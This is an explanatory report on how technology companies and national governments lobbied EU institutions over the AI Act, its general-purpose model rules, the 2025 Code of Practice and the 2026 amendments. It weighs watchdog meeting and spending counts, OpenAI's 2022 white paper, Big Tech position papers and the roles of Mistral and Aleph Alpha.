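# Industry lobbying of the European Commission on the AI Act and its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

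## What was being decided, and how the lobbying is measured

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Technology companies have lobbied over its contents ever since it was proposed. Within the Commission, they mainly lobbied DG CONNECT (also written DG CNECT), the department for digital policy, which drafted the Act. The AI Office, which is part of DG CONNECT, supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It also organised the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act.

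After the Commission proposes a law, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each adopt a position. Negotiators from all three institutions then settle the text in closed meetings called trilogues. The Council adopted its position on the AI Act in late 2022, and Parliament followed in June 2023. The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after a final 36-hour session, and Parliament approved it in March 2024. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to parts of the Act, known as the AI omnibus, and the institutions agreed on them in May 2026.

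### Builder or user

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It would have banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones in areas such as hiring, policing and migration, and left nearly everything else alone. A model built for no specific purpose fits badly into that scheme, because the same language model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants. The Act calls such a model a general-purpose AI model, while drafts from 2023 often called it a "foundation model".

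A software firm might buy access to such a model and build a tool for sorting job applications. If the law regulates uses of the model, the software firm and the employer must check the tool for bias and answer to the regulator, while the company that trained the model has few or no duties. If the law regulates the model itself, its developer must assess and reduce risks before anyone builds on it, including risks from uses the developer may never hear about.

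Microsoft wanted the AI Act's duties to apply to uses of AI. *Byte by byte*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes minutes of a March 2023 meeting at which the company asked the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". OpenAI had argued the same in a 2022 paper. The argument has some merit because a developer can't foresee every use, most uses are harmless, and a firm that uses a model for hiring knows far more about hiring than the developer does. But some faults enter during training, and a firm building on the model can't inspect the training data. A bias in one model also appears in every product that other firms build on it. Stanford researchers, who introduced the term "foundation model", listed built-in bias and the use of copyrighted training data among the risks.

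So the treatment of these models was the main issue at stake, and few companies stood to gain from it. At one point in the trilogue, negotiators discussed a top tier of "very capable" models subject to outside audits. The Future Society, a policy research group, estimated that about ten providers would fall into this tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Rewording one article could shift the cost of compliance from those providers to their customers.

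The institutions' own positions shifted during the negotiations. In late 2022 the Council wanted to apply some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the hard questions for the Commission to answer later. In March 2023 the two MEPs in charge of the file proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. By June Parliament had settled on a position between these two. Foundation models would not count as high-risk by default, but their developers would have to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and developers of text and image generators would have to publish a summary of their copyrighted training data. The December deal was lighter still, with transparency duties for most models and further duties only for the most capable.

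### The two watchdog groups

Two campaign groups obtained many of the documents about this lobbying and did much of the counting. Corporate Europe Observatory, in Brussels, has worked since 1997 against what it regards as privileged corporate access to EU policymaking. It refuses money from companies and EU institutions and is funded by donations and foundation grants. For 2024, its *Who we are* page lists €149,000 from the Adessium Foundation, €129,570 from George Soros's Open Society Initiative for Europe and €70,167 from Reset, a funder whose stated goal is to stop Big Tech from profiting off public harm.

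LobbyControl, in Cologne, does similar work with a German focus and gets most of its funding from supporters. Its accounts for 2025 show about €1.10 million in membership fees and €230,000 from foundations (LobbyControl, 2026). Its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025/2026* (2026), reports 13,225 donors.

Both groups campaign for strict digital rules, a legally binding lobby register with penalties for false entries, and "firewalls" between officials and the tech industry, modelled on the EU's existing commitments on tobacco. Their conclusion that companies "captured" or "undermined" the AI Act is the view of one side in the dispute. Their campaigning gives much less reason to doubt the figures and documents they use, because companies and politicians declared most of the figures themselves and public bodies released many of the documents.

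### What each kind of evidence can prove

The easiest evidence to get is in the registers. Lobbyists enter their budgets in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbyists, and officials and MEPs publish some of their meetings. The meeting entries show who met and roughly what they discussed, but those from the years of the AI Act don't record what anyone asked for.

Researchers use access-to-documents requests to obtain emails, minutes and position papers, which can show what a company wanted and when. The legal basis at EU level is Regulation 1049/2001. Fanta, for example, invoked it in *New rules regarding meetings with interest representatives* to ask for the Commission's internal papers on its new meeting rules. These requests give an incomplete record because individual MEPs are exempt from them and a phone call may leave no documents.

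Researchers can also set a lobby paper beside the legal text and look for matches. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) does this for the Digital Omnibus, the package of November 2025 in which the Commission proposed loosening both data-protection and AI rules. Its examples vary a good deal in strength:

- DigitalEurope, a trade association to which all the Big Tech companies belong, asked the Commission to clarify that pseudonymised data (names swapped for codes) is not personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably re-identify people. The Commission proposed a rule of almost exactly that content.
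- Google asked the German government to support letting companies refuse people's requests for their own data where answering would take "disproportionate effort". The Commission proposed letting companies refuse where a person abuses the right. Both changes narrow the same clause, but by different tests, and the German government had lobbied for a change there too.
- On decisions taken by software alone, the two groups themselves conclude that insurers, and not the tech companies, were probably decisive.

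Even a near-perfect match can have more than one explanation. Officials may have copied the idea, heard it from somebody else, or held it all along. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives tech money, made a similar argument to SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of multinational companies, for SOMO's study *Innovation or irrelevance*. The think tank said it would have reached the same conclusions without its funders. SOMO replied that companies fund such work because the results generally suit them. Telling these explanations apart requires a draft from before the lobby paper, a draft from after it, and ideally an official's note giving the reason for the change.

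### Counting the meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 (87%) were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups, and one with academics or research institutes. Google had ten meetings with commissioners and their personal staffs.

In an article published shortly before the March 2024 vote, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put the corporate share of meetings for 2023 at 78%, without describing a method or mentioning the earlier figure. *Byte by byte* came out while the trilogue was still running, so its count can't cover the whole year, which may explain part of the gap. For timing to explain all of it, industry's share of the later meetings would have to be much lower. If there were thirty more meetings, for example, only about fifteen could have been with industry. The group may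 also have classified the organisations differently the second time. Its publications don't give enough detail to settle the question, but on either figure industry had at least three quarters of the meetings.

For Parliament, the group used records that the website Parltrack collected on 12 October 2023. MEPs had by then declared 277 meetings on AI that year, 185 of them with industry. Industry's share was two thirds, up from 56% in 2019 to 2022, while civil society had about one in ten. MEPs held 225 of the 277 meetings before Parliament's June vote. The busiest month was March, with 67 meetings, when the proposal to treat ChatGPT-like systems as high-risk was under discussion. The coders relied on the title and subject fields, so they will have missed any meeting that an MEP entered under a vaguer label such as "digital policy".

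The Commission count has a bigger gap, because in 2023 only commissioners, their cabinets (personal staffs) and directors-general had to publish their meetings. The Good Lobby, an advocacy group, estimated that this covered around 400 people. The head of DG CONNECT was among them, but the directors, heads of unit and desk officers below that rank were not, so a company could have met them every week without any public record.

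That has partly changed. Since 1 January 2025, a European Commission decision has required all staff with management functions, down to heads of unit, to publish their meetings. The Good Lobby puts the new total at 1,500 officials, who must also publish minutes with the main arguments and conclusions. Daniel Freund, a Green MEP, welcomed the rules but objected that they leave out staff below management level, who often do the drafting. The reform came too late for the AI Act itself, but it covers the last half-year of work on the Code of Practice and the whole argument over the AI omnibus. It also makes comparisons over time less reliable, because part of any rise in published Commission meetings after 2024 will be due to more officials publishing them.

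The newer counts give a rough idea of scale. The large tech companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs in the first half of 2025, according to the two watchdogs' figures (Marinescu, *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*, 2025). AI was the subject they raised most (MLex, *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high*, 2025). In October 2026, the Financial Times counted 302 meetings between Google and the Commission or Parliament since the June 2024 election, 257 for Apple and 239 for Amazon, each more than any single European company had (Andersen, *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU*, 2026). The newspaper called its numbers estimates because it had found errors and gaps in the records. They cover every subject, from cloud computing to child safety, and only 22 of Google's 302 meetings concerned the Digital Omnibus.

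Influence cannot be inferred from the number of meetings alone. In the same count, the environmental group WWF had 431 meetings in the period, well ahead of Google, yet green groups still struggled to stop changes to EU climate policy.

The overall figures also provide a baseline for the AI figures. In the Financial Times data, business had a little over 63% of all meetings with registered groups. *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (LobbyControl, 2026), citing the news service Table.Media, reports that Commissioners' cabinets, whose meetings were public all along, held 69% of theirs with companies and business associations in 2025. The comparison is rough because the counts differ in scope, but the AI figures of 78% and 87% are higher than both.

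### Counting the money

The tech sector declared spending €97 million on EU lobbying in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, a rise of more than half in four years, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Two watchdog groups added up entries in the Transparency Register to get these totals. The 2023 total covers 651 companies and associations. Meta declared the most in 2025, at €10 million, and *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) puts Microsoft and Apple at €7 million each.

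The totals include lobbying on the EU's laws on online platforms and digital competition, and they are not broken down by law, so they do not show how much was spent on AI. The €73 million in the groups' June 2026 report covers only the 23 tech lobbyists that declare €1 million or more, so comparing it with the €151 million does not show that spending halved.

Companies declare their lobbying spending in bands, and the groups generally use the bottom of each band, which lowers the totals. The totals are also lower because firms' declarations do not automatically include what they pay for outside help. Transparency International EU found that the five biggest tech firms paid 26 consultancies and law firms between €3 million and nearly €8 million a year. LobbyControl and its partner suspect widespread under-reporting, but when they complained to the register's secretariat in 2025 about suspect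 entries from all sectors, only €2.45 million of the €47.7 million in changes were additions. The rest were reductions and deleted entries. The groups now remove implausibly large entries before they rank the big spenders. The upward trend in tech spending is probably real, but the exact totals are less reliable than their frequent repetition suggests.

### The case for talking to industry

Industry's standard answer to these figures is that officials need technical knowledge to write workable rules, and that the regulated firms have it. This is partly right, particularly for general-purpose models, which few organisations can build. But technical briefings are hard to separate from lobbying. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, told Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI gave her a presentation on what ChatGPT could do and, at the same time, called for "flexibility" in the rules.

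The need for expertise also doesn't explain why academics had only one of the 97 meetings. Universities had people who understood these models too. In 2023, a Stanford team checked the leading models against the requirements in Parliament's draft and found that most developers fell well short. The meeting count understates academics' access to the Commission, because they have other ways in, such as its expert groups. But industry also had a majority in the advisory group on AI that the Commission set up in 2018, with 37 of the 56 experts by SOMO's count.

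## OpenAI's 2022 white paper and the US companies' case against rules for models

OpenAI began lobbying the Commission on the AI Act several months before it released ChatGPT. TIME obtained records of the lobbying through freedom-of-information requests and published them in June 2023. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's note of the meeting, they feared that the Act would class general-purpose AI as high-risk and that more and more systems would get that label by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that the visitors described their safety work but never said what good regulation would look like.

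In September 2022 OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper with replacement wording for several provisions. The company was mainly worried about the high-risk label. Systems with that label must meet requirements on traceability and human oversight, and undergo a conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements) before they go on sale.

Perrigo wrote that several of OpenAI's proposals had reached the "final text" of the law, but there was no final text in June 2023. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, MEPs had adopted amendments by 499 votes to 28 and sent the file back to committee for negotiations. The position the European Parliament (2024) adopted the following March replaced those amendments. Some of OpenAI's requests look more successful in the June amendments than in the Act,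 and others look less successful.

### Models that could be put to high-risk use

In June 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed duties for providers of general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. A provider could avoid these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused".

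OpenAI thought it qualified for the exemption but feared losing it under this proviso. A company that studied how people might misuse its model would have reasons to expect misuse and would lose the exemption, while a company that did not study this would keep it. OpenAI wanted to delete the proviso and exempt any provider that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it.

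The objection to the drafting is sound. But OpenAI's replacement wording named nobody to check the assessments, so providers would have judged their own work. Others objected to the exemption in any form. The Mozilla Foundation's *The EU's AI Act and Foundation Models* called it a "boilerplate legal disclaimer", and the Future of Life Institute (2023), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, called it a loophole for the world's best-resourced companies.

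The Council's position of December 2022 kept both the exemption and the proviso, so OpenAI did not get its most precise request. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) explains that Parliament's June 2023 position instead put duties on foundation models regardless of their risk category. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported making these models a separate category.

OpenAI avoided the high-risk label it feared in 2022, but the adopted Act also regulates models separately. Every provider of a general-purpose model has documentation and copyright duties, with exceptions for some open-source models, and providers of the most capable models have further duties on systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm. Providers cannot remove these duties with a disclaimer, but a customer that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose generally takes on the high-risk duties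 itself.

### Text and images that could pass as human

The April 2022 draft report by Parliament's lead MEPs would have classed a system as high-risk if it produced text that could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". A similar clause covered realistic fake audio and video of real people. OpenAI pointed out that these clauses could make GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E inherently high-risk. It asked the legislators to drop them and rely on an existing article, amended if necessary, about telling people when content is artificial.

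The text clause was broad, since almost any fluent paragraph from a language model would meet the test. Parliament left it out in June 2023. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights groups, told Perrigo. The adopted Act deals with the problem mainly through transparency. Providers must mark generated content in a machine-readable way, and people must be able to tell when they are dealing with a chatbot. Of OpenAI's four main requests, this is one of the two that came closest to being met.

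The timing makes it hard to credit the white paper alone for Parliament's change of position. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, in March 2023, six months after OpenAI sent the paper, the lead MEPs were still proposing to classify systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a centre-right MEP, objected that this would catch many harmless activities. OpenAI was lobbying between March and June, when Parliament changed its position, but some MEPs were also arguing for the same change. Because MEPs are exempt from access-to-documents requests, there is little evidence of what persuaded them.

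### Updating a model without a new assessment

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system required a new conformity assessment. OpenAI said that it changed its systems constantly, for example to keep up with new forms of hate speech, and that a new assessment each time would delay safety improvements. It proposed exempting changes made for safety unless the provider could reasonably expect them to harm anyone. If harm emerged, the provider would have to withdraw the change and get a new assessment before trying again.

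OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the rule might not apply to it as a provider of general-purpose systems. The rule would still affect high-risk products that OpenAI or its customers built on the models. OpenAI raised the subject again on 31 March 2023, when it demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to Commission officials. An employee stressed the importance of "learning by operating", OpenAI's phrase for releasing a model and adjusting it as people use it. OpenAI also told the officials that it could make the model refuse to explain how to create dangerous substances. Perrigo noted that researchers had already found ways around such refusals.

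Neither Parliament's position nor the adopted Act contains the safety exemption. Both exempt changes that the provider planned for in its initial assessment, so a planned safety update doesn't need a new assessment, but an unplanned one may. OpenAI may have had little to do with even this partial gain, since the 2021 proposal already exempted planned changes to systems that keep learning after release.

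### Job descriptions and exam questions

The Commission had listed recruitment and education as high-risk areas, in wording that covered "advertising vacancies" and "assessing students". One of OpenAI's customers used GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions. OpenAI worried that the list would cover this use and tools that draft exam questions for teachers to edit. It accepted that a system should be high-risk if it makes hiring decisions or provides the main basis for them. It proposed text that would limit most of the entries to systems that make decisions about people or evaluate them.

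Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital-rights group, told Perrigo that a later exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The Council's version exempted systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision. ETCentric's *European Council Weighs in on the Artificial Intelligence Act*, quoting the news site Euractiv, credits that idea to the Czech government, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2022. Parliament wanted a listed system to count as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. During the trilogue, the Commission suggested a "filter", a set of conditions under which providers could decide for themselves that their systems were not high-risk.

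OpenAI got nearly everything it wanted on this point. The adopted Act contains such a filter, which exempts listed systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. Providers that use the exemption must document their reasoning and register the system. The list now refers to "targeted job advertisements", so it probably doesn't cover a tool that only drafts a job description.

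Many others did too. Uber had complained to the Commission about the blanket treatment of AI in employment, and *EU AI Act* (2023), a paper by the employers' organisation Polish Confederation Lewiatan, asked to limit that category to "uses which are actually high-risk". Over a hundred civil society groups opposed the filter, and Parliament's own legal service warned that it gave producers wide discretion to decide whether the strict rules applied to them. Corporate Europe Observatory counts the filter as a major win for Big Tech, though Big Tech shared that win with employers and several governments.

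In the white paper, OpenAI also welcomed a Czech proposal of 15 July 2022 to let the Commission remove uses from the high-risk list, and the adopted Act includes that power. This match alone does not show another success for OpenAI, because the Czech government had made the proposal about two months before the white paper.

### Public support for regulation

Chander said OpenAI had used talk of public benefit to "mask their financial interest in watering down the regulation". Leufer summarised the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate" and said the company refused to let its own safety measures become a legal minimum. That criticism is a little unfair, since OpenAI did propose writing some of its practices into law in the misuse clause. But it proposed them as conditions for an exemption, not as the minimum for all companies that Leufer wanted.

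OpenAI replied that it had provided the overview and its comments "at the request of policymakers in the E.U." This is plausible, because the Commission source complained that the company had offered no proposals in June. Even if policymakers requested the paper, OpenAI chose what to ask for in it, so it wasn't neutral advice.

The story drew attention because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spent the previous month calling for AI regulation around the world. In May 2023 he told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke the licence. In written answers to senators, Altman (2023) added that companies could make voluntary commitments on matters such as testing before release, before new laws fully applied.

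The two positions are technically compatible, since one can want licences for the most powerful systems and still think that GPT-3, a 2020 model, should not count as high-risk merely because somebody might use it to screen job applicants. Altman's remark in London the same month is harder to reconcile with his testimony. He said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, and soon afterwards said it had no plans to leave. A licensing agency could keep a model off the market altogether, a stronger power than any Parliament was then proposing for foundation models. The white paper also proposes no binding rules for more powerful models. At the least, Altman's public statements gave a very incomplete picture of what his company wanted from the AI Act, the only comprehensive AI law under negotiation.

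After the Act entered into force, OpenAI openly criticized the EU's approach to regulating AI. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations* quotes Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, urging the EU to "reset and rethink" that approach.

### What Google, Microsoft and Meta asked for

Corporate Europe Observatory obtained the other companies' papers from the Swedish government, which had received them during the trilogue. Meta's 134-page paper copied the negotiators' four-column table, which showed the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council side by side. In the fourth column, where the negotiators would enter their agreed text, Meta put "Meta's suggestion". It proposed rewording dozens of provisions and gave justifications, work that few campaign groups have the staff to do.

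Microsoft preferred Parliament's "more targeted approach" because it thought the Council's text would make too many general-purpose systems high-risk, while Google preferred the Council's focus on uses. In its October 2023 paper *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google argued against sorting models by the computing power used to train them. It said two models might use the same amount even if only one had careful data checks and safety testing. Google wanted regulators to look at performance, much as they crash-test cars instead of inspecting how the manufacturer built them. But it admitted that such tests were not yet well established and wanted voluntary codes to settle the details, which in practice would have postponed the hard part of the regulation, deciding how to test models.

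The table compares the main requests with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Request in 2023 | Who made it | Outcome in the adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Limit duties to the most capable models in high-risk uses | Google | Rejected: duties apply to models whatever their use |
| No threshold based on computing power | Google | Rejected: training above 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of systemic risk |
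| No compulsory testing by outside experts | Google, Microsoft | Largely accepted: providers may test in-house, but the Commission can appoint experts |
| No disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Rejected: providers must publish a summary of training content |
| No reporting on environmental impact | Google, Meta | Partly accepted: providers document energy use only |
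| Limit transparency to deepfakes, or to images, audio and video | Google, Microsoft | Rejected: chatbots are covered too |
| Exempt models not placed on the market | Microsoft | Largely accepted |
| A code of practice written with industry | Google | Partly accepted: the Code exists, but alongside binding duties |

The companies lost several of these arguments outright, which weakens the claim that they dictated the rules. But they gained more than a count of wins and losses suggests, because the adopted Act has no general requirement for the outside audits that negotiators had discussed for the most capable models.

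### Microsoft's paper of 13 October

Corporate Europe Observatory's most serious allegation is that Microsoft had "insider knowledge" of the talks on the AI Act. In a paper dated 13 October 2023, Microsoft told governments that the Act should focus "only on the most capable category of models". The group says the press first reported the negotiators' tiered approach on 17 October.

The trade press had reported the basic idea two weeks earlier. According to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), dated 3 October, the news service Contexte had described a Commission suggestion of basic duties for all foundation models and heavier ones, possibly including outside audits, for those with significant impact. The Commission planned to present it to governments on 6 October. The Spanish presidency then consulted governments on possible compromises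 between 4 and 12 October, according to the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a restricted note dated 17 October. By the 13th, officials from all 27 countries could have known about the plan, as could any lobbyist who subscribed to Contexte. Microsoft could therefore have written that sentence without inside information, though it may have had some.

### When many parties want the same change

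By autumn 2023 the argument for regulating uses had many supporters. Around fifteen trade associations made it in a joint letter on 29 September, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023). The German digital association Bitkom (2023) gave perhaps the best example. A tool for detecting skin cancer has to take skin colour into account, while a tool for choosing job applicants must ignore it. One model could power both, so its developer can't carry out a single sensible risk assessment for every use. That reasoning doesn't apply to problems that matter in many uses, such as a model producing dangerous instructions, which the developer can still test for.

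Bitkom also welcomed a joint paper in which France, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia and Ireland sought to take foundation models out of the Act. The US government had sent its own suggestions in August. One was that experts checking the models need only be "sufficiently" independent.

Many parties asked for similar things, so a match between one company's paper and the law is weak evidence of that company's influence. The wider support also doesn't show that the change would have happened without Big Tech, because almost all the global technology companies are members of Bitkom, and Google, Microsoft and Meta were sending their drafts directly to national governments. But France and Germany also had an obvious reason of their own to want the change, since each hoped a domestic start-up would compete with OpenAI.

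## Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments, from the 2023 deal to the 2026 amendments

A company that wants to change an EU law can persuade its own government instead of the Commission. The government's ministers and diplomats then argue for the change in the Council. The AI Act needed a qualified majority there, meaning at least 55% of the member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Four countries with more than 35% of the population can block a text. France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half the population, so they needed only one ally to block the Act.

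Corporate Europe Observatory argued in its March 2024 article *Trojan horses* that two start-ups developing language models, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had used this route to weaken the Act. The group wrote that their lobbying "tipped the scales" after months of pressure from the US companies. It relied on research by LobbyControl and Observatoire des Multinationales, a French group that does similar work.

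### Mistral and the former minister

Former Google and Meta researchers founded Mistral in April 2023, and the company raised €105 million within weeks. Just over two months after the founding, its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, to discuss generative AI. Few companies with 22 employees get a meeting at that level, but the topic alone does not show what Mistral asked for.

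Mistral had even better access in Paris. President Macron invited it and another start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and the top of the state had announced something based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory treats this as evidence that the start-ups shaped France's position on the AI Act. But Polu doesn't mention the Act in the quoted remark, and Macron was also announcing money for AI companies that summer.

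Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. While in office, he told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation" and that he would accept different rules in Europe and the US to get it. A year later, as a co-founding adviser to Mistral, he called the planned rules for foundation models "counterproductive" and wrote that they would in effect prohibit European language models from emerging. Between the two statements, ChatGPT had come out and many people had changed their minds about AI, but O had also acquired a stake in Mistral, which the rules would cover.

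According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the HATVP, the French ethics authority that can restrict what ministers do after they leave office, barred O from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in tech companies. The group says his Mistral shares "reportedly earned him" €23 million. Mistral was not publicly listed, so this was probably the paper value of his stake. If the ban on tech shares was as broad as the group's summary suggests, it is hard to see how he could hold Mistral shares at all. French senators criticised him over the conflict of interest, but the group cites no ruling against him.

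The ban on lobbying is harder to apply. Writing an article about an EU law may not count as contacting former colleagues. O's seat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI is more awkward, because it gave him a formal way to advise the prime minister. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also sat on the committee, along with economists, academic researchers and people from Google, Meta, Renault and Dassault Systèmes.

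O also helped start an open letter, published two weeks after Parliament's vote of June 2023, in which executives from about 150 European companies attacked the draft Act. They warned of "disproportionate compliance costs" for anyone developing or using foundation models and of a widening productivity gap with the United States. The other two initiators were René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, whose venture fund La Famiglia had invested in Mistral. Most of the signatories would have been customers of model providers. Rules on models would have spared them some work checking what they bought, so it is a little surprising that they signed. They may have expected providers to pass on the costs or to keep some models out of Europe.

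### Aleph Alpha in Berlin

Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, the most senior officials below minister. Chancellor Olaf Scholz, economy minister Robert Habeck and digital minister Volker Wissing were among them. In August the company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended the cabinet's retreat at Meseberg, where he met the whole government.

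LobbyControl obtained Aleph Alpha's lobby papers, which are better evidence than the meetings. The company wanted the law to regulate applications of AI, not the models, and the German government took up that point. But Google, Microsoft and the trade association Bitkom were making the same argument, so the government could have got it from any of them.

The economy ministry (BMWK) also wanted to be seen with AI companies. In an internal memo of April 2023, before the meetings began, its officials recommended "making the BMWK visible" in AI because the media were covering the subject heavily.

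In October, French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives to discuss cooperation on AI. Afterwards Habeck called for "innovation-friendly regulation", including for general-purpose AI. Corporate Europe Observatory also quotes him as saying, at a meeting of the three countries, that Europe's future competitiveness depended crucially on developing AI in Europe.

### The compromise of December 2023

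Parliament's position of June 2023 would have required the provider of a foundation model of any size to show the authorities how it dealt with foreseeable risks, including those to the environment, democracy and the rule of law. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy resisted any binding rules for these models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of one trilogue meeting. In a joint paper that November, the three governments proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first.

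In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on binding duties for providers of all general-purpose models, which the three governments had opposed. Most of these duties concern transparency. Providers must prepare technical documentation, give information to firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

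The negotiators dropped Parliament's requirement that providers of smaller models look for risks and reduce them. A provider below the threshold has to document its training data, but it doesn't have to check, for instance, whether its model is biased against women before other firms build hiring tools on it. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that only GPT-4 exceeded the threshold, while the Commission thought Google's Gemini probably did too. Either way, Mistral and Aleph Alpha were below it. Mistral also gained from lighter documentation duties for open-source models, since it had released its first models for anyone to download.

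"Trojan horses" for Big Tech is a slightly odd name for the two start-ups, because the compromise benefited them more than it benefited Big Tech. It put the heaviest duties on their American rivals and spared the start-ups. The large US companies also gained, because their smaller models got the same light treatment and the outside audits were gone.

Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis said that late changes had improved it significantly. But days after the deal, Macron complained that Europe was regulating things it would no longer produce. France, which had evidently wanted more than Mistral needed, withheld its approval until February 2024.

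### What the governments wanted anyway

The strongest evidence for the watchdogs' claim is that France changed its position. As chair of the Council in June 2022, it proposed the duties for general-purpose systems that OpenAI then tried to soften. A year later it was leading the opposition to duties on models. Mistral was founded in the meantime, and its adviser had been the minister in charge of digital policy for most of France's Council presidency. But the chair is supposed to look for compromises, so the 2022 text may be weak evidence of what France itself wanted.

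ChatGPT appeared in the same twelve months and convinced many governments that language models would matter economically and that American companies were far ahead. Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, took part in Mistral's first funding round, so the state had its own financial interest in the company. Neither Italy nor the four smaller countries that had joined France in asking to leave foundation models out of the Act had a company like Mistral to protect.

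The start-ups probably mattered most as an argument, because a French minister could defend protecting Mistral more easily than protecting Google. They could also tell officials which duties a small developer could afford. This influence may explain why the threshold ended up where it did. But the governments had their own reasons to oppose strict rules, and no published document shows France or Germany giving up a position because one of these companies asked. The companies may have tipped the scales, but the evidence doesn't establish much more than that possibility.

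### Microsoft's €15 million

In February 2024, less than three months after the deal, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral, in which it would invest €15 million and offer Mistral's models on its cloud servers. The timing was embarrassing for politicians who had defended Mistral as Europe's answer to the American companies. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies had already been preparing the partnership during the negotiations. According to him, many people involved in the Act had noticed Big Tech's lobbying ease off towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work".

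Green MEPs then asked commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front, in breach of lobbying transparency rules. The suspicion was reasonable, but two facts count against its strongest version. Microsoft's €15 million investment was less than 1% of Mistral's value at the time, and the two companies had taken different positions on the Act. Microsoft's paper of October 2023 asked for rules on "the most capable" models only, while Mistral opposed rules for models altogether. Mensch argued publicly that November that the law should regulate products. He also argued that heavy duties on models would favour large companies that could afford to comply, which a front for Microsoft would have had little reason to say.

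Neither fact rules out talks between the companies before December. Emails or a dated draft of the contract would settle that, but none has become public. The Commission and Britain's competition authority both said they would examine the partnership under competition law. In May 2024 the British authority decided that Microsoft had not gained enough influence over Mistral for the deal to count as a merger. That decision did not resolve the lobbying question.

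In 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory quoted sceptics who doubted that firms as small as Mistral and Aleph Alpha could keep up with the American companies. They were right about Aleph Alpha, at least as far as the largest language models go. It stopped trying to compete with those models in 2024 and turned to helping companies and public authorities use AI. Mistral, by contrast, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, most of it from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, at a valuation of €11.7 billion.

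### From "champions" to a delay

Once the Act was law, European companies tried to delay it. On 3 July 2025, the heads of more than 40 of them sent the Commission a letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop" on the rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Mensch signed it, although a week later Mistral announced that it would sign the Code of Practice. Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, said he had refused to sign the letter because it did not go far enough. He wanted the EU to rewrite the rules.

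A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause and no grace period. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 as planned. But four and a half months after the spokesman's statement, in the AI omnibus of November 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

In their January 2026 comparison of the proposal with lobby papers, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found three matches on the AI Act.

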